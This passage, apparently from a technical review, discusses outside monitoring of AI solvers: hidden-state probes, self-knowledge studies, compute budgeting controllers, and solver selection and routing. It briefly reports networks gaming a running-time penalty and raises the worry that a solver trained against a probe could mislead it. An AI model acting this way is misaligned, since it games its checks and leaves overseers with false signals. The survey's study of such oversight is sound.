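Xiao and colleagues removed parts of the shared predictor's input to find out what it had learned. The predictor was 7 percentage points more accurate with the question and the solver's chosen option than with the question alone, and the full wording of the response raised accuracy further. Much of its skill therefore comes from checking the option against its own knowledge of the subject. Some comes from phrasing, such as the difference between "4" and "I believe the answer is 4", and some from recognizing which questions models tend to get wrong.

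The solver's name mattered less. Removing it from a version given only the question and the chosen option lowered accuracy by 2.6 points but AUROC by only 0.005. So this predictor contains a lot of information about the subject and rather little about any particular solver. When a solver works on problems beyond the predictor's knowledge, the predictor has to rely on phrasing and the record, and its advantage will probably shrink.

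### Questions on which models disagree

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that tests like these can hide privileged knowledge. They used three models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. To predict whether Llama, for example, would answer a question correctly, they gave the question to one of the three models, recorded its hidden states at the last token before any answer, and trained a linear probe on those states. They call the probe a *self-probe* if the states come from Llama and an *external probe* if they come from Gemma or Qwen.

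Across all the questions, self-probes had no advantage on mathematics, and only Gemma's had one on factual questions. But Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best source for predicting the other two models' errors, so they seem to be more informative in general.

The models were either both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of the factual questions and 75 percent of the mathematics problems. Suppose Gemma's hidden states contain a private signal of whether Gemma can recall a fact. Llama usually succeeds on the same questions, so an external probe on Gemma's hidden states can use that signal to predict whether Llama will be right. The external probe may then match Llama's self-probe even though each relies on private information about a different model.

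Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the probes on the *disagreement subset*, the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, a signal that Gemma will succeed can't be used to predict that Llama will too. They trained the probes on all the questions. A probe trained only on the subset could learn to reverse Gemma's signal, since Llama's result there is always the opposite of Gemma's.

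On factual questions, the self-probe now outperformed the external probes in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Its lead was near zero in the network's early layers and grew with depth, which fits a signal that builds up as the model retrieves a fact. In mathematics, the self-probe had no consistent lead at any depth, and the external probes usually did better on one of the two problem sets. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that what makes a mathematics problem hard is visible in the problem itself, whereas what a model remembers is specific to that model.

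They put the factual advantage at about 5 percent, meaning that the self-probe covers about 5 percent of the distance between the best external probe's AUROC and a perfect score. When they added the larger Qwen-3-32B as another outside source, the self-probes led by 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers. Together, these two measures of the lead imply that the self-probes' AUROC on these questions was only about 0.50 to 0.57, close to guessing. The best single layers gave larger leads, of up to 0.081. The private signal seems to be real, but it helps little in the cases where it is most needed.

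The design also handicaps the external probe. If Gemma's states indicate that Gemma will succeed, a probe trained on all the questions will predict that Llama succeeds too, and that prediction is always wrong on the disagreement subset. Some of the lead may come from this penalty. But the penalty arises only if Gemma's states contain something specific to Gemma's recall, so it casts doubt on the size of the private signal but not its existence.

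The main models have 7 to 9 billion parameters. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, was also tested as a solver and showed a clear self-probe advantage on two of the three factual datasets and none on the third. Linear probes can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form, although small nonlinear probes gave the same pattern. The mathematics result is encouraging for a theorem-proving system because it suggests that an outsider can predict success from the problem about as well as a probe of the solver's internal states can. However, the problems had short final answers, and one set had only about 140 to 220 disagreements per pair of models. The study included no proofs or programs.

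### Error signals that the solver does not report

The self-probe in that experiment is a state reader, and a wrapper with a state reader may get more information from the solver's hidden states than the solver can report.

Agolli cites a comparison from *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) in which a probe detected a model's errors better than the model's own assessment did. For Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.85 and the model's own assessment had 0.74. The probe read the hidden states at the exact words of the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. A probe at the end of the response scored only 0.71. On mathematics problems, the probe at the exact answer scored 0.92 and the model's own assessment scored 0.60.

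Some of the probe's lead reflects poor self-assessment. For Llama 3-8b-instruct on the same mathematics problems, the model's self-assessment scored 0.59, a simple measure based on the answer's word probabilities scored 0.89, and the probe scored 0.95. A wrapper that reads only output probabilities could therefore achieve most of the probe's improvement over self-assessment. Orgad and colleagues did not test whether another model could have found the errors by reading the same answers, so their result shows that reading the solver's internal states works better than asking it, but doesn't establish that the solver holds information outsiders lack.

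Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, studied what a solver does with such signals. Gemma 3 27B answered more than 7,000 trivia questions and stated its confidence. The researchers then showed it each answer and asked it to say whether the answer was correct and to try again. Gemma judged 98 percent of its right answers correct, but also 68 percent of its wrong ones.

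A probe on Gemma's hidden states just after the answer, before the model received the request to check it, predicted with an AUROC of 0.958 which wrong answers Gemma would flag. The best prediction from its stated confidence and output probabilities scored 0.715. A wrapper could use the probe to predict the result of a self-check without running one, but this is of limited use because the self-check misses two-thirds of the errors.

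The same states also weakly indicated which errors Gemma could fix. Among 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, the probe predicted whether the second answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.614, while the outward signals did no better than chance.

To test whether the model uses this information, Kumaran and colleagues corrupted its representation of the answer, which almost eliminated its ability to detect errors. Restoring the original hidden state at just the position after the answer recovered about 74 percent of that ability. Erasing the state at this position alone had no effect, apparently because the last word of the answer carries the same signal. Using this signal counts as self-monitoring, but it doesn't require a self-concept.

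The signal may not require the model to distinguish its own answers from anyone else's. Kumaran and colleagues also showed Gemma false answers that it had not written. On d′, a measure of sensitivity that corrects for a general tendency to answer "yes", Gemma scored 1.67 on its own answers and 2.57 on the most plausible of the false ones. So the signal looks more like a check of whether an answer fits a question than a special view of the solver's own reasoning. This interpretation is also consistent with Qwen3-8B's difficulty in judging itself.

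### Predicting behaviour

The strongest result in favour of privileged access concerns a model's behaviour, not its correctness. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict features of their answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character or whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking option. They trained each model, and a second model, on examples of the first model's behaviour. Both then predicted the first model's behaviour on new kinds of task, without writing out their reasoning.

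Binder and colleagues found that Llama 70B and GPT-4o each predicted their own behaviour more accurately than the other model did. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 percent on itself, and Llama scored 36.6 percent on GPT-4o. When GPT-4o was given more examples of Llama's behaviour, its accuracy levelled off at 35.2 percent. Binder and colleagues also retrained GPT-4o on another model's answers. On prompts where this changed its behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent, even though nobody had trained it on hypothetical questions about the change.

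Binder and colleagues suspect that the model runs part of the computation it would use to answer, then reads a property such as the second character from the result. They found no such success when the outputs were longer, as when the model had to name the main character of a story it would write, and they found little or no transfer to other tests of self-knowledge.

If the proposed mechanism is right, the advantage matters little for outside calibration. A wrapper can run the solver to find the second character of its answer, but not to check whether the answer is right, because running it again gives only another answer from the same solver.

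Similarity may also explain the advantage, since a model is more similar to itself than to any other model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which models predicted other models better the more similar they were, with no further benefit when the two were the same model. The paper interprets the results together as showing that models do model themselves better than others, because of their own learned abstractions, but not that they inspect their own processing. The wrapper could use a second copy of the solver, which would share those abstractions.

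*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller advantage in newer models. A model made a decision, such as whether a described patient had heart disease, and explained it. Separate predictors then guessed the model's decision about a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The model's own explanations removed 30 to 36 percent of the predictors' errors, depending on the model family. Explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer to the original case removed 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points less. A reasoning model's explanation might draw on a reasoning trace that outsiders can't see, but the Gemma models had no such trace and still showed an advantage, though it was the smallest.

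Other tests found that models had no advantage over outsiders. Aoki and colleagues describe a test by Song and colleagues of whether models can report their sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly they pick words. Asked to write a "crazy" sentence, a model generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting, and another model could infer the temperature just as well from the text. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read records of their own measured behaviour and predicted their behaviour on new tests, with an average correlation of 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, an outsider given the same records, reached 0.28. The models also did no better with their own records than with another model's.

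These findings are compatible. A solver can be better than outsiders at reproducing its own next answer, because it has the machinery that produces that answer. Estimating how often the solver will be right or how it usually behaves depends more on a good record and someone who can interpret it, and the solver has shown no comparable advantage at this.

### What a state reader can recover

In principle, a state reader can recover anything the solver can report about an answer, because that information passes through hidden states that the wrapper can copy. The practical difficulty is finding and interpreting it.

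Access to a model's hidden states does not guarantee better predictions about it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked an AI agent to predict whether a specific change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Some versions of the agent could use tools that describe the model's hidden states in words or as lists of features. Across two models and three families of predictor, none of the three tools tested improved on reading the transcript alone. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the changed part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never how that part caused the behaviour. A correctness probe avoids this difficulty because its designer fits it to one question, using hundreds or thousands of known answers.

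Orgad and colleagues found that trained probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. On other tasks, the probes were no better than the solver's output probabilities. A wrapper for algebra, geometry and trivia may therefore need three probes, each trained on its own labelled answers. A company that rents access to a closed model may not be able to read the model's hidden states.

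The wrapper also depends on the solver not adjusting its hidden states to mislead the probe. Aoki and colleagues tested a related ability by asking models to repeat a fixed sentence and maximise a score, without telling them that the score came from a probe on their hidden states. Over 50 rounds, with four models and three datasets, any effects were small and inconsistent. This is some reassurance for models of 8 to 70 billion parameters that get feedback only within a conversation, but not for a solver whose weights are trained against the probe.

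A text observer with a good record and enough knowledge of the subject can recover most of the information about correctness that anyone has yet found, and in mathematics perhaps all of it. A state reader adds a few hundredths of AUROC on contested factual questions. It beats the solver's own verdict by much more, about 0.1 on trivia and 0.3 on mathematics in the experiments by Orgad and colleagues. These results give a designer no reason to let a solver assess itself for calibration, as long as the wrapper has labelled answers and can read the hidden states where it needs them.

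## Can an outside controller decide how long a solver should think?

A controller that sets computing time must estimate how much the answer would improve with more work, whereas a calibration wrapper estimates whether the current answer is right. A solver with a 30 percent chance of being right may need one more minute, or it may be stuck on a problem it will never solve.

### Performance profiles

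An *anytime algorithm* is a program that always has an answer ready and can usually improve it with more time, like the planner in Cox and Raja's example. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys ways to control such programs in mobile robots, real-time diagnosis and other settings where finding the best answer takes too long or costs too much.

To control a solver from outside, a designer first runs it on many sample problems and records the average quality of its answers after each amount of time. These averages form the solver's *performance profile*. Suppose a route planner's average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.60 after one second, 0.80 after two, 0.88 after three and 0.91 after four, and each second of delay reduces an answer's value by 0.05. The third second adds 0.08 to quality, which is more than the delay takes away. The fourth adds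 only 0.03, so an outside scheduler should stop the planner after three seconds. The scheduler needs a clock, the performance profile and the delay penalty, but no information about how the planner works.

The profile is information about the planner's competence, and the scheduler holds it. Its weakness is that it describes the average problem. On some routes the planner will find the best answer in the first second, and a scheduler that tracks only elapsed time will let it run for two more seconds without any benefit.

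Reasoning models, language models that write out their reasoning before they answer, behave roughly like anytime algorithms. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025), models did worse on mathematics and programming when interrupted early than when interrupted late. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) plots performance profiles for language models, with quality against the number of *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write. It summarises each profile by the area under the curve, which distinguishes a model that does well early from one that reaches the same final score slowly.

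However, some of the interrupted models kept reasoning inside the answer, for example in the comments of a program. A controller should therefore count all the output tokens, because counting only those in the reasoning section will underestimate the compute used.

### Halting inside the network

A network can also learn when to stop. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, added a *halting unit* to a recurrent network, which applies the same step repeatedly. After each step, the unit takes the hidden state as input and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The network stops when these numbers add up to at least 0.99, then outputs a weighted average of the steps' outputs. Training minimises the prediction error plus τ times a penalty for time, where τ is adjustable.

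One task was to decide whether a row of 64 numbers contained an odd number of ones. Without the halting unit, the network was wrong nearly 40 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With it, the average error was below 5 percent for values of τ up to 0.03. Much of this gain may come simply from the extra steps, since the network without a halting unit took only one. Graves found that the network's behaviour depended heavily on τ and that there was no obvious way to choose τ. *PonderNet* (2021), which builds on this design, separates the number of steps run in training from the learned rule for stopping.

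The halting unit is a clear case of self-monitoring without a self-concept, but training can teach a network to evade the penalty on running time. When training penalised the expected stopping time instead of the total, networks kept the penalty low by assigning most of the stopping probability to the first step. They then kept running and made their later outputs large enough to dominate the average despite their low probability. Training cannot alter an outside clock in this way. The designer can also adjust an outside controller without retraining, as with an abstention gate. Many language models nevertheless set their own reasoning time, including Claude models with adaptive thinking.

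### Fixed limits and forced continuation

A reasoning model normally ends its reasoning by generating a special marker. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) controlled the length of the reasoning by inserting or removing this marker, a method they call *budget forcing*. If the reasoning reaches a limit, the controller inserts the marker and the model gives its best answer so far. If the model generates the marker too soon, the controller removes it and adds "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry". After "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and found three.

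The controller observes only the number of tokens and whether the marker has appeared. Even so, forced continuation raised s1-32B's score on the AIME24 mathematics competition from 50 to 57 percent, or from 15 to 17 of the 30 problems. Muennighoff and colleagues had trained this model on 1,000 worked solutions. The improvement levelled off after about six continuations, and too many could send the model into repetitive loops. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaced "Wait" with a trained token, which produced larger gains, but only where "Wait" had already helped.

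Cutting the solver off from outside works much better than asking it to limit its own thinking. The forced cut-off worked in every test run. When the prompt stated a maximum number of tokens, s1-32B kept to it in only two of five runs, because it could not count tokens reliably even after training to do so. When the prompt limited the number of reasoning steps instead, the model wrote fewer but longer steps.

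Forced continuation relies on the solver more than the cut-off does. The word "Wait" prompts the solver to recheck its own work, so the controller decides when checking happens but the solver still does it. A designer who wants to keep error checking outside could use the extra computation for fresh attempts, none of which needs information about the others, and choose among them with a verifier or a vote.

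More reasoning also doesn't guarantee a better answer. Muennighoff and colleagues sampled solutions until one fitted under a length limit, and found that stricter limits gave higher accuracy. They suspect that short solutions tend to be on the right track from the start, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking. If so, length partly reflects difficulty, and a controller can use it as evidence.

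### Putting a price on computation

Many problems often share one budget, so time spent on one leaves less for the others. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) divide the budget by penalizing computation. Let A(x, b) be the probability that the solver gets problem x right with budget b, and let C(b) be the amount of computation that budget uses. They aim to maximize the average of A while keeping the average of C at or below a limit B.

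The controller sets a price λ per unit of cost and gives each problem the budget with the highest value of

A(x, b) − λC(b).

If the resulting average compute use is above B, the controller raises the penalty on compute, and if it is below B, the controller lowers the penalty. This search is quick because a higher penalty can only move problems to smaller budgets.

Once average compute equals the limit B, no other allocation within that limit can have higher average accuracy. For each problem, the controller already chooses the amount of compute that maximizes accuracy minus a compute penalty. An allocation with higher average accuracy and no higher average penalty would have to exceed that maximum on at least one problem, which is impossible.

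Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard. The solver gets 90 percent of the easy ones right with 1 unit of computation and 92 percent with 4. On the hard ones, it gets 30 percent right with 1 unit and 60 percent with 4. The three extra units therefore add 2 percentage points on easy problems and 30 on hard ones. If the controller requires a gain of more than 5 points per extra unit, or 15 points for all three, it gives them only to the hard problems. The solver then uses 2.5 units on average and gets (90 + 60) / 2 = 75 percent right. Giving the extra units to the easy problems instead uses the same amount of computation but gets (92 + 30) / 2 = 61 percent right. Giving them to a random half of all problems gets 68 percent right.

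However, the hardest problems should not always get the most compute. The controller should give the least to problems that the solver is nearly certain to solve or has almost no hope of solving. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) gives a formula for repeated attempts at a problem where one success is enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an extra attempt after the first k raises the chance of success by p(1 − p)^k. After four attempts, a fifth adds about 0.01 percentage points when p is 90 percent, 8 points when p is 20 percent and 1 point when p is 1 percent. The formula assumes that a verifier can recognise the successful attempt.

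### Setting the budget from the question

To find the right budget before the solver starts, a controller has to predict A(x, b) from the question. Zhai and colleagues first measured it on 200 competition problems from a collection called MATH. For each problem, they drew 48 answers from a solver and calculated how often a majority vote among 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 answers was right. They used these figures to work out the ideal allocation, then trained a small classifier, made of decision trees, to predict it from 16 features. Nearly all the features are simple facts about the question's wording, such as its length and whether it contains fractions. One is a measure of uncertainty from a single quick run of a language model. The controller's other information about the solver comes from the 9,600 answers used to work out the ideal allocation.

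The controller's best result was with Qwen2.5-7B and a limit of 3 answers per question on average. It reached 55.4 percent accuracy, against 49.1 percent for a uniform budget, a relative gain of 12.8 percent. This comparison slightly favors the controller, which used 2.58 answers per question, while the uniform budget used 2 because it could be set to 2 or 4 but not 3. Voting also works poorly with two answers, since nothing settles a disagreement, and a single answer scored 49.5 percent. A random allocation that used 2.98 answers per question scored 51.5 percent, so choosing which questions got more answers added about 4 points.

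Zhai and colleagues report that the classifier agreed with the ideal allocation on 91 to 99 percent of questions. These figures vary so little from run to run that they probably cover all 200 questions, including those used for training. On held-out questions, the classifier agreed 82 percent of the time, while giving every question a single answer would have agreed about 75 percent of the time. One of their analyses also lists the solver's accuracy on a single attempt among the inputs, but a controller could not compute this for a new question without the correct answer.

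The pattern behind the ideal allocation looks more solid. Going from 1 to 16 answers raised Qwen's accuracy by 6.5 points on the easiest of three difficulty levels, 8.5 on the middle level and 4.3 on the hardest. The other two solvers, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, also gained most on the middle level. With the same limit of 3 answers, the ideal allocation gave 63 to 69 percent of the questions only one, because more would not have helped. The similarity between solvers suggests that the useful budget depends mainly on the problem, at least in mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues' probes also suggest this, since a model's own hidden states predicted its mathematical errors no better than another model's did.

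The savings depend on how varied the problems are. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) cites an earlier method that saved 0 to 10 percent of the computation on a full set of chat prompts, but 25 to 40 percent on a subset that combined the least and most variable ones.

A controller can also consider how severe an error would be. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) shows that the ideal priority is the severity of an error multiplied by the gain from more computation. Because the gain is hard to know in advance, its scheduler ranks software-repair tasks by predicted severity alone. With the same total budget, it solved more of the high-stakes tasks, while overall accuracy hardly changed. This suits a divided system well because severity depends on the users and their situation, which the solver doesn't need to know about.

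### Watching the answers arrive

A budget set in advance cannot be adjusted to how the work is going. Another kind of controller samples a few answers, then uses them to decide whether to sample more. *Early-Stopping Self-Consistency* (ESC) stops when a fixed number of answers in a row, usually five, are identical. *Adaptive-Consistency* (ASC) stops when there is at least a 95 percent chance that the solver gives the leading answer more often than the runner-up. If the controller starts by treating every split between the two answers as equally likely, four matching answers put this chance at 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 percent, so it stops. Three put it at about 94 percent, so it samples another. DEER applies a similar idea within a single piece of reasoning by prompting for trial answers at points where the reasoning changes direction.

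ESC and ASC observe only the solver's final answers and need no record of its past successes. But agreement among those answers shows only that the solver's answer is stable, and a stable answer can be wrong. In *AERA* (Wang, Tsang and Qian, 2026), the solver answered 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. As more responses came in, its combined answer changed from wrong to right 42 times and from right to wrong 14 times between successive checkpoints. In six of those 14 cases, the majority had grown.

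AERA, short for Adaptive Evidence Residual Allocation, is a controller that predicts such changes. The solver is a frozen Qwen2.5-7B model that can produce up to 128 responses per question. After 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 responses, the controller either stops the solver or lets it continue to the next checkpoint. The controller receives 55 numbers that describe how the answers are distributed, how this has changed, how similar the responses are in meaning and how much computation they have used. From these, a small network estimates the chance that the current answer is wrong but would be right at a later checkpoint. To train it, Wang and colleagues generated all 128 responses in advance and checked the combined answer at every checkpoint. The controller's input never includes the correct answers or later responses.

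Wang and colleagues compared AERA with simpler rules on the science questions and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Stopping rule | Responses, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSM8K | Responses, GPQA | Accuracy, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 | 32.0 | 93.99% | 32.0 | 37.75% |
| Always 128 | 128.0 | 94.12% | 128.0 | 38.65% |
| ESC | 20.3 | 94.31% | 115.8 | 38.85% |
| ASC | 9.4 | 94.43% | 81.8 | 38.99% |
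| AERA | 8.7 | 94.35% | 34.0 | 38.44% |

Wang and colleagues chose AERA's threshold for these results after seeing the full set of outcomes. AERA matches ASC on GSM8K and uses less than half as many responses on GPQA. When they shuffled AERA's budgets among the questions, accuracy fell by 1.2 points on GSM8K and 4.5 points on GPQA, so the controller identifies questions that benefit from more work. Yet giving every GPQA question 32 responses was only 0.7 points less accurate than AERA, a difference of one or two questions.

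In a stricter test, AERA's threshold was set on 50 school problems before the system was run on 300 new ones. AERA got 92.61 percent right, compared with 93.01 percent for the full 128 responses, and used 96 percent fewer tokens. A fixed budget of 4 responses scored 92.47 percent, so nearly all of that saving is available without a controller. AERA stopped after 4 responses on 283 of the 300 problems. When both thresholds were set in advance by the same rule, ASC did as well as AERA on the school problems and better on the science questions.

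AERA's clearest advantage was on the 16 science questions where the combined answer changed from right to wrong at some point. It got 69 percent of them right with about 17 responses per question, while ASC got 37 percent right with 110. The sample is small, and nobody could have identified these questions beforehand, but the result supports the idea that a controller should predict improvement instead of relying on present agreement.

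Wang and colleagues left the solver's weights unchanged, but the solver already had some self-monitoring. Earlier training had taught it to abandon an unpromising attempt and start again, and AERA uses the rate of these restarts as one of its inputs. AERA thus shows that an outside controller can choose the number of responses while the solver still makes decisions about its progress within each response.

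### When the controller misjudges a problem

In the example with easy and hard problems, suppose the controller mistakes each kind for the other with probability q. It still spends 2.5 units on average, but accuracy falls to 75 − 14q percent. If it misjudges one problem in five, it gets about 72 percent right. At q = 0.5 it does no better than random allocation, and above that it does worse. Zhai and colleagues prove a more general result. The average loss, which accounts for both accuracy and computation, is at most the probability of choosing a wrong budget times the largest loss a wrong budget can cause. In their tests, most wrong choices were close to the ideal budget and did little harm.

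A controller that judges difficulty by a question's wording can make systematic errors. In *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling*, Kashaniyan and Jannesari (2026) used readable rules to decide how many answers, up to 8, a solver should sample for each question, based largely on the question's length and vocabulary. MATH was harder than GSM8K for both of the small solvers they tested, yet the controller cut the number of answers by 11 and 15 percent on MATH and by only 1 and 4 percent on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MATH fell from 31.5 to 29.7 percent. The controller probably made larger cuts on MATH because its rules treat long questions as complex, while competition problems can be short and difficult.

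Better predictions of difficulty mainly save computation. *AVIS* (2026) describes a controller for a model that answers questions about images. Its difficulty predictor was right 79 percent of the time. Replacing it with predictors that were right 70 or 72 percent of the time increased computation without consistently improving the answers. Controllers that score partial reasoning can help less on the hardest problems. In *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* (2026), adaptive control produced strong gains on the four easier levels of a mathematics test but weaker gains on the fifth, where the scores were less reliable.

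The log shows the computation wasted when a controller stops a solver too late, but it doesn't show when stopping too early has lost an answer the solver would have found. A designer can detect lost answers by running a random sample of problems to the full budget and comparing the results. For high-stakes uses, Wang and colleagues recommend a minimum budget for every question and a way to escalate difficult ones.

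## Can an outside selector choose the right solver for each problem?

When a solver is stuck, a different solver may help more than extra time. In the 2014 SAT Competition, a contest for programs that solve logic problems, the best of 35 solvers solved 77 percent of 300 problems. Picking the best solver for each problem would have raised that to 92 percent. An outside controller can try to make this choice using each solver's past results.

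### Rice's formulation

*The Algorithm Selection Problem* (Rice, 1975), a technical report that appeared in print the following year, gave this task its standard form. The formulation has four parts: a set of problems, a set of measurable features of those problems, a set of algorithms, and a measure of performance such as running time or accuracy. For a problem x, the selector computes the features f(x), applies a map S from features to algorithms, and runs the algorithm S(f(x)). The aim is to find a map that gives high performance over the problems people need to solve.

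To build the map, a designer runs every algorithm on sample problems and records the features and the results. The designer then fits a model to this record to predict either each algorithm's performance or only which algorithm will do best. The record describes how competent each algorithm is, but only the selector needs it.

A selector can only tell problems apart by their features, so if two problems have identical features, it must choose the same algorithm for both, even if they need different ones. Kotthoff (2012) recounts in *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems* that Rice called the choice of features "one of the most important, yet nebulous, aspects" of the task. Kotthoff also notes that most research on algorithm selection ignores why one algorithm beats another, because a selector only has to predict that it will.

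### SATzilla

A SAT problem is a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false. A solver either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. Engineers use SAT solvers to check hardware designs and plan schedules. A solver that is fast on one formula may be far too slow on another of the same size.

Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011) describe a selector for these solvers in *SATzilla*. They collected 4,811 formulas from earlier contests and ran seven solvers on them for up to 20 minutes per run. They also computed 48 features of each formula. Some are simple counts, such as the number of variables. Others measure, for example, how much progress basic search procedures make on the formula in about a second each.

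For each solver, Xu and colleagues fitted a model of the form

log(running time) ≈ w · φ(x),

where φ(x) is a list of selected features and products of features, and w is a list of weights. They used the logarithm because running times range from milliseconds to weeks. A run that hit the 20-minute limit showed only that the true time was longer. Xu and colleagues therefore filled in the missing time with the model's own estimate, given that it exceeded 20 minutes, then refitted the model and repeated this until the estimates settled.

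When SATzilla received a new formula, it first ran one or two solvers for a few seconds to solve easy cases. It then computed the features, predicted each remaining solver's running time and started the one with the shortest prediction. If that solver crashed, SATzilla started the next best.

SATzilla won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze in the 2007 SAT Competition, against more than 30 solvers. In a separate test on a mixture of random, handmade and industrial formulas, it took 159 seconds on average, while the best of its component solvers took 389. It also solved 20 percent more formulas within the time limit. On industrial formulas, it was only 23 percent faster than the best component. Computing the features took too long on 15.5 percent of the industrial test formulas, so SATzilla used a fixed solver for those.

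None of the component solvers had a self-concept or a record of its own success rate. Some monitored their own search a little. MiniSat, for example, gives priority to variables involved in recent contradictions. SATzilla didn't use those internal signals and treated each solver as a black box with a running time.

### The share of the gap closed

A selector's accuracy means little without two reference points, which Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Algorithm Selection*, define. The *single best solver* is the one that does best on average over the whole set of problems. The *ideal selector* picks the best solver for every problem, which nobody can do in practice because it requires knowing the results in advance. The share of the gap closed is

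(selector − single best) / (ideal − single best).

Suppose the best single solver gets 70 percent of problems right, an ideal selector would get 85 percent, and a real selector gets 76 percent. The real selector has closed (76 − 70) / (85 − 70), or 40 percent, of the gap between the best solver and the ideal selector. If the real selector got 68 percent, this figure would be negative, and the designer would do better to use the best solver for every problem.

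Kerschke and colleagues report that leading selectors for SAT and similar problems have closed between 25 and 96 percent of the gap between the best single solver and a perfect selector. Selection helps most when the solvers have different strengths and features that take little compute can show which solver suits a problem.

### Portfolios and cascades

A designer can avoid predicting the best solver by running several. A *parallel portfolio* starts all of them at once and stops when one succeeds. With n solvers on separate processors, it finishes about as soon as the ideal selector would, but uses up to n times as much computation. A schedule runs the solvers one after another, each with a time limit. SATzilla runs a short schedule of this kind in its first few seconds.

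Portfolios suit problems where a correct answer is easy to recognise. If a SAT solver returns values for the variables, a simple program can check whether they make the formula true. But if five language models give five different answers to a medical question, the system needs a verifier to choose among them.

A *cascade* tries a cheap language model first and passes the question to a more expensive one if the answer fails a quality check. FrugalGPT is an early example. The check works like an abstention gate, except that the system escalates the question instead of abstaining. Suppose the cheap model costs 1 unit per question, the expensive one costs 10, and the check accepts 60 percent of the cheap model's answers. The average cost is 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5 units, half the cost of always using the expensive model. But every wrong answer that the check accepts stays wrong, and escalating a question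 that both models fail wastes 10 units. Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) also point out in *LLM Router* that the cost grows with every stage a question passes through.

### Routers for language models

A *router* sends each question to one language model before any model has answered it. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ten routing methods using 33 models and 21 datasets, with 391,645 scored answers in total. Twenty of the models are small, with around 7 billion parameters, and the other 13 are large models at various prices, including GPT-5.

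Some small models led in mathematics and others in programming or logic, so choosing well between them could help. Yet the leading routers achieved similar accuracy, including Avengers, which groups similar questions without training a neural network. Their accuracy was also close to that of a simple rule that uses the best model for each dataset. Most of their benefit may therefore come from recognising the subject, for example by telling a programming task from a mathematics problem.

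The routers did badly when few models could answer. On 410 test questions that at most three of the 20 small models got right, Avengers chose a successful model 24.6 percent of the time and another router, EmbedLLM, 23.2 percent. A random choice would have succeeded at most 15 percent of the time, so the routers had some useful information about these questions, but not much. When choosing among the large models, several recent methods did no better than always using the single best model, including the commercial router from OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models.

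Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *The Routing Plateau*, which tested 21 routers on five benchmarks. The best routers were 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points less accurate than the ideal selector. On average, only 0.22 points separated the top five. One of the strongest methods was also one of the simplest. It finds the past questions most similar to the new one and picks the model that did best on them.

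Part of such a gap could be luck. If nine models guess independently on a question with four options, at least one will be right 92 percent of the time, and the ideal selector gets credit for picking it. To test this, Lu and colleagues drew ten answers per question from each model on one benchmark and counted a model as correct only if most of its answers were right. The ideal selector's accuracy fell only from 82.7 to 81.7 percent, so luck that varies from one run to the next explains little of the gap on that benchmark. The test can't rule out that some models consistently favour an option that happens to be right.

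### Why routers favour the strongest model

Suppose a router can't tell the questions in some group apart. Model A gets 80 percent of them right, model B gets 60 percent, and their errors are independent. The router's best policy is to send every question to A, because sending some to B at random would lower its accuracy. It will then score 80 percent and miss the 12 percent of questions that only B gets right (0.2 × 0.6), while an ideal selector would score 92 percent. To do better, the router needs evidence that identifies the questions only B gets right.

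The routers that Lu and colleagues tested mostly lacked such evidence. On hard questions, which only a small minority of models got right, the routers chose the strongest model about as often as they did overall, even though the correct answers to these questions were spread much more evenly among the models. Hard questions made up 9 to 43 percent of each benchmark but accounted for 53 to 81 percent of the gap. Good routers chose different models on up to 70 percent of questions, but their overall accuracy was nearly the same because each one's gains roughly cancelled its losses.

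More training didn't close the gap between the routers and the ideal selector. Lu and colleagues increased the training set from about 23,000 questions to 302,000, used a larger network to process the questions and trained that network specifically for routing. Together, these changes raised the average accuracy of eight routers by 1.24 points to 69.4 percent, still 13.27 points below the ideal selector. The simple method that looks up similar questions matched that average when it also had the larger training set.

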